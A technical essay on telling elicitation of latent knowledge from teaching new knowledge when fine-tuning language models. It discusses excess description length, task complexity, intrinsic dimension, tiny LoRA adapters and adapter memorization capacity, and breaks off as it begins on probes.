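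To tell whether a few labels brought out existing knowledge, researchers need to know how quickly a model without that knowledge would learn from the same labels. The simplest comparison is a randomly initialized network, which can expose some shortcuts. But it can't read English, so it would fail at chemistry questions even if the pretrained model's only advantage were being able to read them. A fairer comparison would use a model with similar general skills that lacks only the knowledge in question.

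Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, came close to this with controlled pretraining. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 10,000 arithmetic problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8, leaving out every problem that used zero as a number or had zero as its answer. They had first trained one network on English text with the mathematical notation removed, while another had no language pretraining. Neither could extend its arithmetic to zero without further training.

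The network that had learned English then improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples involving zero. The network without language pretraining learned it too, from about twice as many examples. Language pretraining clearly helped, but most of the speed must have come from something else. Both networks could already add and subtract the other digits and had seen the symbol 0 in answers such as 10, so they had little left to learn. The first network's fast improvement therefore doesn't, by itself, show that it already understood zero.

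If the model that lacks the knowledge needs far more labels, the case for elicitation is stronger but not conclusive. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves a result about a small network that has learned several useful features in pretraining and must then learn one that was absent. The number of fine-tuning examples it needs grows only in proportion to the number of input dimensions. For a network that learns the whole task from scratch, the number also grows with the number of features. Pretraining can therefore reduce the number of labels needed to learn a feature even if it didn't teach that feature.

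### When more examples keep helping

Some researchers have argued from the rest of the curve that fine-tuning does teach. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the idea, proposed in a 2023 paper called *LIMA*, that models learn almost everything in pretraining and that a small number of examples then gives them the right style. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy kept rising roughly as a power law:

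accuracy ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

Here *D* is the number of examples, and *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task.

They also sorted the mistakes of Llama-3 models by type. On grade-school math, formatting mistakes had mostly leveled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. The kind of example also mattered. A model trained on the 1,000 general examples from *LIMA* solved 14.7% of the math problems, compared with 46.5% for one trained on 1,000 math examples. Yet GPT-4o, as a judge, preferred the first model's responses 84% of the time, so measuring only such preferences would not have revealed the difference.

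Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification, though they allow that the models may have been learning to apply reasoning they already had. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues in response that most of the gain still comes early in training. Performance with one large mathematics dataset kept improving up to 14.3 million examples, but the essay attributes the vast majority of that improvement to the early part of training. It also accepts that fine-tuning can teach new skills, and says the hard part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

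The reply is right that a slow tail doesn't show that the early gain was taught. Elicitation might take the chemistry model from 40% to 80%, and new facts might account for the last 5 points. But coming first doesn't make the early gain evidence of elicitation. Under a power law with *b* = 5, a model that scores 20% after 100 examples would score about 32% after 1,000 and 50% after 10,000. Each example adds less than the one before, so the curve flattens on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic horizontal axis, which such studies often use, the same curve gets steeper. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* attributes part of the wider dispute to the lack of a precise definition, which has let the two sides argue about different things.

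An experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues shows that a few labels can teach a model new facts. They collected 100 news events from after the training cutoff of Llama-3-8B and fine-tuned the model on a question and answer about each. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 8% to 65%. On questions that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the singer in the news item, it rose from 12% to 37%. The model can't have learned about these events in pretraining, so it learned about them from the labels, which contained the facts it was tested on. A gain from a few labels is much better evidence of elicitation when the test questions depend on facts that the training examples don't contain.

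Scores don't always jump after the first few examples. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (He, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models on a larger model's reasoning traces. The models' scores on competitive programming fell at first, then rose steadily with more traces. This looks more like teaching, and it suggests that the small models that didn't benefit from 29 traces might have improved with thousands. But a slow start doesn't prove that an ability was missing, because some of the password-locked models needed hundreds of multiple-choice answers to recover knowledge they certainly had.

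## How many bits does fine-tuning add?

Counting labels gives a worked solution the same weight as a single letter, and doesn't reflect how probable the answer already was under the model. Counting bits avoids both problems. Researchers can do this with little more than the ordinary training records, because the training loss is a measure of information.

### Loss as the length of a message

A language model gives each possible answer a probability. If the correct answer gets probability *p*, the cross-entropy loss on that question is −log₂ *p* bits. The loss is 1 bit for a 50–50 guess on a yes-or-no question and 2 bits for a blind guess among four options. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 93%, the loss is about 0.1 bits.

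The loss is also the length of the message needed to tell the correct answer to someone who has the same model and can see its predictions. The message takes about −log₂ *p* bits, because an efficient code uses short messages for likely answers and long ones for unlikely answers. The length can include a fraction of a bit because the sender can pack many answers into one message.

Donoway and colleagues base EDL on prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential"), which they explain with an example. Alice has fine-tuned a model on a set of questions and answers, and she wants Bob to have the same model. Bob has the base model, the questions and Alice's exact training procedure, but not the answers. Sending him the trained weights could take billions of bits, so Alice sends the answers instead.

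Alice encodes the first answer using the base model's predictions. Bob decodes it with his copy of the model, and then both of them train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical. Alice encodes the second answer using the updated model, and so on. As the model gets better at predicting the answers, each one takes fewer bits. If Alice trained on the data several times, Bob can do the same without receiving any more bits, since he now has all the answers.

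The length of Alice's whole message is the sum of the losses on each answer just before the model trained on it. Some of those bits never become useful knowledge, because even the finished model can't predict every new answer perfectly. EDL subtracts the bits that the finished model would still need for the same number of new questions:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × L_test

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first label before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of labels, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new questions. Suppose two models each train on eight yes-or-no chemistry questions and finish with a test loss of 0.1 bits.

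| | Loss on each label, in order | Sum | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Second model | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Both models are no more accurate than a coin flip before training and equally accurate after it, so comparing those scores would not show a difference between them. But the first model needed only one label to nearly reach its final accuracy, while the second needed most of the labels. Donoway and colleagues interpret the first pattern as elicitation.

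### How EDL changes with more data

Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. If training elicits an ability, they expect this figure to fall from the start. For example, the first model in the table would still absorb only about 1 bit from 80 labels, so its EDL per label would drop from 0.125 bits to about 0.0125. If training teaches an ability, they expect the figure to rise at first and then fall.

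They explain the rise with a toy model of a task made up of *K* separate facts. Each example involves one fact, picked at random, and the learner knows a fact once it has seen it. An unknown fact costs Δ more bits than a known one. After *n* examples,

EDL / *n* ≈ (*K*Δ / *n*) × [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) e^(−*n*/*K*)]

With 100 facts and a Δ of 2 bits, EDL is about 0.09 bits per example after 10 examples. The learner has picked up about 10 facts, but a new question will probably be about one of the other 90. EDL per example peaks at 0.60 bits at 179 examples, then falls to 0.20 by 1,000 because most examples now repeat what the learner knows. Donoway and colleagues' formula puts the peak at 1.79*K* examples, where *K* is the number of facts, when the learner has seen about 83% of them. However, they describe EDL as accelerating until the learner has seen nearly every fact, which would take about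 500 examples here.

The figure eventually falls in both cases, so a developer who first measures it at 500 examples could mistake teaching for elicitation. For a new skill with only five parts, the figure would peak at about nine examples, and few experiments would detect the rise.

Learning an answer format can cause the same mistake. Once the model knows the format, the format adds nothing more to total EDL, so its contribution per example shrinks with more examples, while the subject's contribution per example may still be growing. The combined EDL per example can dip before it rises, and a developer who stops during the dip will see the elicitation pattern. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself.

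Another of their toy models, hypothesis collapse, explains how a single example can be enough. Suppose a model considers eight readings of a yes-or-no task equally likely, and only one of them predicts "yes" for the first question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. If the label is "yes", encoding it takes 3 bits, and the other seven readings are ruled out. If the model can already carry out the remaining reading, it needs no more training.

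So one yes-or-no label can carry more than 1 bit when it is surprising. In the example, "no" would have carried only 0.19 bits, and the average over both answers, which is the label's entropy, is about 0.54 bits. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so Donoway and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the mutual information between a label and the underlying rule can be large even when the label has little entropy.

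A low EDL doesn't prove elicitation, because the rule may be easy to identify. In the shifted alphabet example, a learner that expects some shift needs at most 4.7 bits to find the right one of the 26, even if it has never used that shift before.

### Testing the two patterns

*Bits That Count* tests these predictions on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. Donoway and colleagues report that both patterns held in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching did to reach comparable performance.

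In a control experiment with randomly shuffled labels, EDL fell to almost zero. With random answers to four-option questions, each label takes about 2 bits to encode when the model first sees it. The model may later memorize the answers, but each new one will still take about 2 bits, so the two terms in the formula cancel. If memorizing makes the model overconfident on new questions, EDL can become negative. The control confirms that EDL doesn't simply measure how much training took place, but the control can't show whether a positive EDL came from elicitation or teaching.

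Dividing EDL by the number of trainable weights gives the bits per trainable weight. A LoRA adapter can match full fine-tuning until it has to absorb too much information per weight. Donoway and colleagues put this threshold at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight for elicitation and more than 1 bit per weight for teaching. For an adapter with 65,536 weights, that means roughly 650 to 6,500 bits for elicitation and over 65,000 for teaching.

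They say the reason for these values is an open question. The adapter is probably not full at 0.1 bits per weight, because *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2 bits per weight when it memorized random sequences. The elicitation threshold may be low because there was little to absorb. If so, the threshold is not independent of the evidence from total EDL.

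The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed what the model knew beforehand. The model first learned a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then trained on a related task that had shown the teaching pattern without this preparation. This time the task showed the elicitation pattern, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Since the task was the same, the preparation must have caused the difference. However, a skill that a model has just practiced may be easier to bring out than one it picked up from scattered web pages. The same concern applies to password-locked models.

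### What can distort the count

EDL depends on how the developer runs the training. If the learning rate is too low, a model that already knows the chemistry may improve slowly and produce losses like those in the second row of the table. Batch size also matters, because EDL uses the loss on each label from before the model updates on that label's batch. If a developer trained on all eight labels as one batch, the loss on each would be 1.0 bit, and EDL would be 8.0 − 0.8 = 7.2 bits for both models. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise keeping the training procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks, though the same learning rate may suit one model better than another.

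Small errors in the test loss can also make the result unreliable, because the formula multiplies them by *n*. With 1,000 labels, an error of 0.01 bits in the test loss changes EDL by 10 bits, which may be more than the total needed to elicit an ability. Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting an uncertainty range, especially for small datasets.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss to estimate how much structure the model has learned, which is nearly the same calculation as EDL. It describes the argument for separating structure from noise this way as heuristic, and compares the estimate with a more rigorous one that is harder to compute. The simple estimate is usually larger, but the two often rank datasets in a similar order. So EDL is probably more trustworthy for comparisons than as an exact number of bits.

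Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that Alice's message directly encodes only labels, not weights. They define regret as the message's length minus the finished model's loss on its training labels, whereas EDL subtracts its loss on new labels. They prove that when a model fits its training labels almost perfectly, the average regret is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights. A network that memorizes random answers to 1,000 four-option questions has a regret of about 2,000 bits but an EDL of about zero.

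EDL deliberately excludes memorized answers and counts only what helps with new questions, so it is a poor measure of learning isolated facts. Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B about 100 news events that happened after its training cutoff. If the test questions had covered 100 other events, the test loss would hardly have changed and EDL would have been near zero, even though the model had learned something new. EDL also understates knowledge that is rarely needed. A rule that saves 2 bits on 5% of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.1 bits, so a model could learn a lot about nerve agents from a general chemistry dataset without raising EDL much.

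An EDL near zero can therefore mean that the model learned nothing, that it learned things the test didn't cover, or that it needed very little information to improve. Only the last is elicitation, and developers have to compare EDL with the gain in performance to recognize it. An EDL of one bit with a 45-point gain suggests elicitation. The same EDL without a gain suggests that the training didn't work or that the model was already showing everything it could do.

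Even then, EDL doesn't show how the model makes its better predictions. The model may understand the chemistry or may have found a statistical shortcut. EDL also applies only to supervised fine-tuning so far. Reinforcement learning has no fixed list of labels for Alice to send, and Donoway and colleagues leave that case to later work.

### The shortest program that does the task

EDL measures what one training run absorbed, but a better run might have needed less. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on any particular run. They define the complexity of a task *T* at score δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use the model:

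C(*T*_δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score of *P* on *T*, using θ, ≥ δ }

Without a language model, a program that solves grade-school math problems would have to be very long, since it would need code for interpreting English. With a language model, a short program that gives the model instructions may be enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model contains about a task as how much the model shortens the program. They restate the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that models learn almost everything in pretraining, as the claim that short programs can perform many complex tasks by using a pretrained model.

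Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, because no general method can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. But any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways:

- A data program contains compressed training examples. When it runs, it unpacks them, fine-tunes the model and answers the test questions. It uses the model's own predictions for the compression, as Alice does.
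- An adapter program contains the finished weights of a LoRA adapter, usually at 16 bits each. An adapter with 65,536 weights takes up about 131 kilobytes.
- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt with worked examples or instructions, and leaves the weights alone.

The program's length includes the Python script but not standard software libraries. It also doesn't count the work of finding the program, so an adapter trained on 395,000 examples adds only the size of its weights.

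The researchers tested the pretrained versions of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion) on grade-school math, English-to-French translation, and instructions with rules a computer can check, such as "do not use commas". Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2%. The scripts alone take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, depending on the method, so about half of that program or more must be ordinary code. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the model to 78.4%, and much longer programs didn't improve on this substantially.

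Prompts generally gave the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length ones, and adapters for the longest. Both sides of the dispute over small datasets can therefore be right if they mean different scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the score in their definition for this reason. They also chose not to set a program length below which adaptation counts as superficial.

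### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. A randomly initialized Olmo3-7B could score at most 1.1% on the math problems, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. To reach its best score, the pretrained model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes for math and 3 megabytes for following instructions. Pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes for its best math score. After their developers post-trained them into finished assistants, both models could reach strong scores with programs of less than a kilobyte.

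The 6.2-gigabyte figure is almost certainly more than SmolLM3 lacked. It is about the size of all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program must have stored essentially a whole fine-tuned copy of the model. Yet Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the full math training set at about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or less than 4 megabytes. A program could store those examples and repeat the training, as Bob does, to get the same weights, so the true complexity can't be much more than 4 megabytes and may be far less.

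They interpret the drop as post-training bringing out what the model learned in pretraining. But the drop would look the same if post-training had taught the model new mathematics, because the definition doesn't count any of the information in the new weights. They note that the post-training data for both models included material for the math and instruction tests, which could explain part of the drop. SmolLM3 also trained on 3.2 trillion tokens between its main pretraining stage and post-training. Its best math score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, so the later training did more than shorten the program needed for the old score.

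A short program can also teach a model something new. The news events in the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues were new to the model, but a prompt could state several of them in a few hundred words, and the model could then answer questions about them. A short program is therefore good evidence of existing ability only when it is too small to contain the knowledge the task requires. This is plausible for the math problems, because 545 bytes can't hold both the English and the arithmetic needed to solve them.

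### Comparing the two measures

Both measures use the idea that a good model can compress what it already predicts well, but they count different things.

| | EDL | Task complexity |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Information from the labels that helps with new questions | The whole program, including code and any examples, weights or prompt |
| What comes free | The base model, the questions and the training procedure | The base model, software libraries and the search for the program |
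| What it depends on | One training run | The shortest program that reaches a chosen score |

The difference is largest for long answers. Suppose that 817 worked solutions contain 4 million tokens, and that fine-tuning lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 bits per token. A data program would need nearly 2 million bits to store the solutions, mostly for details of wording that the model never learns to predict. EDL leaves out those details, so it could be at most about 200,000 bits. If an 800-bit prompt worked equally well, task complexity would be at most 800 bits plus the length of the script, but the EDL of the training run would stay the same.

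Task complexity is therefore less vulnerable to a poor learning rate, because researchers can always replace a wasteful program with a shorter one. But a long program never proves that an ability was missing, since it may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

EDL has the advantage of having been tested by changing what a model knew. Researchers taught the model multiplication beforehand and found that the measure changed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared random, pretrained and post-trained models, which differ in far more than one skill. Their measure could be tested as EDL was, by teaching a model a known skill and checking how much shorter the program for a related task becomes.

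They also suggest using it to judge whether releasing a model's weights would make a dangerous task easier. This requires knowing the difference in length between the shortest program that does the task with the model and the shortest one that does it without the model. Researchers can put an upper bound on the first length but have no good way to estimate the second, so they can't yet measure the difference.

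## Does training very few parameters rule out new learning?

An adapter can't add more information to a model than its trained numbers can hold. Some researchers therefore look at how few numbers they need to train, instead of counting bits. Suppose a developer freezes the chemistry model and trains only 13 numbers, and the score still rises from 40% to 85%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, enough to store a 26-letter phrase. That is too little to hold a chemistry course, so the chemistry must have been in the frozen weights already.

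The argument is strong when training changes only 13 parameters, but much weaker for an ordinary adapter, which has millions of parameters even though researchers often call it tiny too.

### Intrinsic dimension

The idea goes back to Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, who applied an earlier method for studying neural networks to language models. They wanted to know why developers can fine-tune hundreds of millions of weights on only a few thousand examples. Instead of training every weight separately, they trained a short list of numbers and used a fixed random rule to spread those numbers over the whole network:

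θ = θ₀ + *Pz*

Here θ₀ is the full set of pretrained weights, *z* is the list of *d* trained numbers, and *P* is the random rule that turns those *d* numbers into a change for every weight. All the weights can move, but only in *d* independent directions. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest *d* at which training reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the target is 76.5%.

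RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model, needed 207 trained parameters to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 to spot duplicate questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. These counts come from training along random directions, and better-chosen directions would probably need fewer parameters.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks at regular intervals. It kept falling, although pretraining included none of the tasks. They interpret intrinsic dimension, like task complexity, as the length of a task's description for someone who already has the pretrained model.

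The steady fall shows that pretraining reduces the number of parameters that must be trained to learn a task, but it doesn't show when the model has learned it. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) finds that an adapter can be smaller when the frozen model is closer to the model the developer wants. A model may be close because it already has the skill, or because it has most of what it needs to learn the skill.

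In the random-weight experiments in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half the gap, but recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of weights trained and the share of the gap recovered across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families. Suppose that 100 weights recover half the gap and 10,000 recover 95%. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of weights, 10 weights would recover about 19% and 1,000 about 81%.

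The researchers suggest that this relationship could distinguish elicitation from teaching, but a smooth curve has no obvious point where one ends and the other begins. In the example, the last 9,900 weights might bring out knowledge that is harder to reach or store something new.

### Thirteen parameters

LoRA can't train just a handful of parameters. Even at rank 1, it needs 8,192 parameters for each 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. A model has many such matrices, so a rank-1 adapter for Llama3-8B has at least 3 million parameters.

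Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA:

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

*W* is a table of frozen weights. *U*, Σ and *V* describe the directions, usually two, in which the table acts most strongly. Each *P* is a small, fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ. Different tables can share these numbers, so a single number can adjust the whole network.

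They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and compared reinforcement learning with SFT.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to use capacity on every detail of the example solutions, including irrelevant wording. In reinforcement learning, the useful signal is at most one bit per attempt, which records whether the answer was right or wrong. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, that is at most 90,000 bits, and the 13 trained parameters can store only 208 bits.

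One theory in the paper is that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, such as by writing longer answers. Another result in the paper supports this. Under a different set-up, training 13 parameters raised the same model's GSM8K score by only 3.6 points, from 88.2% to 91.8%. Most of the original 15-point gain therefore probably came from how the model answered. But formatting on one easy test can't be the whole explanation, because the model's average over six math tests also rose, from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised that average to 55.2%.

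A small update does rule out one kind of learning, which is memorizing the training answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a limit on how far accuracy can drop from the training problems to new ones of the same kind. If the model attempts each problem many times, the limit is roughly

√[(*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*m*]

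where *C* is the size of the update in bits, *m* is the number of training problems, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 208 bits, 7,500 problems and a δ of 5%, the drop is at most about 10 percentage points. With a million 16-bit parameters, the formula allows a drop of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

The guarantee concerns whether a gain carries over to new problems, not where the gain came from. Zhu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3.5-4B and found guaranteed accuracies 9 to 51 percent above the base model's measured accuracy. They concluded that training gave the model new capabilities. But Morris and colleagues, who used the same kind of adapter, suggested that their model already had the knowledge.

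A small update doesn't rule out new learning, because some new skills take very little information to describe. The shortcut that the grammar model discovered amounts to "do two steps at once", which is 20 characters long. A model would already need the parts of the skill and a way to carry out the instruction, but the instruction itself could be new. Morris and colleagues also didn't use a model known to lack the skill, and the Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Controlled pretraining could show whether 13 parameters are ever enough to teach a new combination.

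### How much an adapter can hold

Researchers have made the same argument about much larger updates. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 long solutions by DeepSeek R1. They compared it with a full fine-tune on two tests of competition mathematics (AIME and MATH500) and one of graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond).

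| Test | Before training | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

Ward and colleagues say the adapter elicited these abilities with minimal changes. It had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter model, but that could still be almost 10 million. "Rank 1" describes the shape of the change to each table and doesn't mean the adapter holds only one piece of information.

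*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* measures how much LoRA adapters can store by training them on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token is drawn from 2,048 equally likely options, so it carries 11 bits, and a full sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, and nothing from pretraining helps predict them. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 404.

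Adapters on a very small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, and rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5. Longer training kept raising these figures slightly, so they are lower limits. The table estimates the capacity of adapters of different sizes at 2 bits per parameter. For TinyLoRA, this assumes that its parameters store information as efficiently as LoRA's.

| Update | Trained parameters | Capacity at 2 bits each |
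|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA on Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 26 bits |
| Rank-1 adapter on Llama3-8B | 3 million | 750 kilobytes |
| Rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-32B | almost 10 million | about 2.4 megabytes |
| Rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model | 40 million | 10 megabytes |

Even the 26 bits in the first row could hold three random two-digit codes, which would be new facts. The rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-32B could have stored far more, nearly 2 bits for each of the about 10 million tokens in its training set. The adapter may well have elicited reasoning that the model already had, but its small size is little evidence for that.

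*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument from rank-32 adapters trained on 100 problems. The adapters matched models trained with reinforcement learning while changing only 0.27% to 0.49% of the parameters. The paper takes this as evidence that the base model already had the necessary reasoning patterns. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.27% would still be about 19 million, so the small number of problems is better evidence than the small percentage.

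Another experiment in the memorization study shows that storage doesn't depend on pretrained knowledge. The researchers attached adapters to a frozen network with random weights. When training could also adjust the overall scale of the network's outputs, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on a pretrained network of the same design.

How much of its capacity an adapter uses depends on the training method. The researchers trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on data containing random two-digit codes. SFT stored 92% of the codes' information. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and so rarely received a reward. A small adapter can therefore teach a model facts when it is trained with SFT.

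### Teaching a procedure with a rank-1 adapter

A rank-1 adapter can probably teach a procedure as well. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-0.8B and two kinds of spatial puzzle. In one, an observer stands at (2, 87) on a map, facing west, and the model has to say whether a landmark at (1, 62) is ahead, behind, left or right. The landmark is mostly to the south, so it is on the left. The other, StepGame, describes where several objects are relative to one another and asks where one of them is relative to another.

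The original model scored 0% on the observer puzzle and 19% on StepGame, mainly because its reasoning looped until it ran out of tokens. A published patch to two tables of weights stopped most of the loops and raised the scores to 22% on the observer puzzle, still no better than guessing among four answers, and 34% on StepGame. Describing the method in the prompt, even with worked examples, didn't help the patched model.

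Yang and colleagues then trained a rank-1 adapter for the patched model on worked solutions to both puzzles. The adapter had 676,416 parameters, or 0.09% of the model, and scored 100% and 98.8%. A larger, rank-16 adapter trained on the same puzzles with answers but no worked solutions scored 24% and 12%.

They also trained a rank-16 adapter on solutions with deliberately wrong conclusions, for example with the observer's answer always turned one step clockwise. The adapted model gave the intended wrong answer on all 128 observer puzzles and 197 of the 200 StepGame puzzles. This shows that the adapter followed the supervision, but it is weaker evidence that training taught the model to solve the puzzles, because a model that could already solve them might also learn to turn its answers by one step.

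The results on new combinations are better evidence. The observer puzzle has 16 combinations of heading and answer, such as facing east with the landmark on the right. The researchers left four of them out of the training data for two further adapters, which scored 50% and 33% on those combinations. An adapter trained on all 16 got them all right. One of the failing adapters would correctly write that south is to the right of an observer facing east, then conclude that a landmark to the south was behind, which is the answer for an observer facing north.

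If training had only brought out a general ability to change viewpoint, the missing combinations shouldn't have mattered so much. Training the adapter seems to have taught the model a procedure built from things it could already do, such as subtracting coordinates and naming compass directions. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could store about 170 kilobytes, far more than a description of the procedure would need. But the model may have had a better method that none of the prompts brought out.

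### When a small adapter fails

It is risky to conclude that the chemistry model lacks the chemistry because a small adapter doesn't improve it, since the result may depend on the training method. In the TinyLoRA experiment, with the same model and 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91% and SFT only 83%. A developer who tried only SFT would have missed more than half of the gain available from an update that small.

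The optimizer, the algorithm that searches for good values, can make a similar difference. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, compared ordinary reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimization on identical TinyLoRA adapters. Bayesian optimization tries some values, counts how many training problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose what to try next. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gains in percentage points on MATH500 were:

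| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 10.3 |

With two parameters, reinforcement learning achieved only about a third of the gain that Bayesian optimization did. A better training signal can also help. Zhu and colleagues first trained a larger adapter with reinforcement learning, then used the resulting model to guide a TinyLoRA adapter token by token. The small adapter got 10% more reward than one trained directly with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps.

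A better optimizer didn't help every model. Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points when Kulkarni and colleagues trained four or fewer parameters with reinforcement learning, and Bayesian optimization did about as well. These models may have less mathematical ability to bring out, or training in a few random directions may not reach it. Morris and colleagues found that a Llama model barely improved when they trained fewer than five parameters but reached 85% on GSM8K when they trained 500.

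Researchers can also mistake too little training for too little capacity. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on one graphics processor for at most 24 hours. Rank-8 adapters learned little, while rank-256 adapters improved some models considerably. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the low-rank adapters' limited capacity. But a rank-8 adapter on all the layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B would have about 9 million parameters, and Morris and colleagues got large gains by training only 13 parameters in a bigger model. The rank-8 adapters may have needed different settings or more than the few hundred training steps the time limit allowed.

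How much an adapter can store also depends on where it is placed. In the memorization study, adapters on a model's MLP layers, which process each token's activations separately, stored 1.5 times as much as equally large adapters on its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, they stored more than four times as much. If the chemistry model fails to improve with an adapter on the attention layers, the developer should at least try the MLP layers before concluding anything.

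In that study, the rank-16 adapter at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on the random network, compared with 2.80 on the pretrained one. The random network's outputs were too weak to give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding one trainable number to adjust the output scale fixed the problem. Without that fix, the low result could have been mistaken for evidence that the adapter needed pretrained knowledge.

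## Can a probe on the frozen model show what it knew?

Fine-tuning changes the model, so researchers who use it as a test have to infer from the result what the base model knew. With a probe, they can examine the base model itself by predicting the correct answers from its activations.

For the chemistry model, a developer could pair each training question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one, then run both versions through the base model. *LUMOS* (2026) measures a model's knowledge this way. It records the activations at the last token in every layer and trains a separate linear classifier for each layer:

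P(the answer is correct) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

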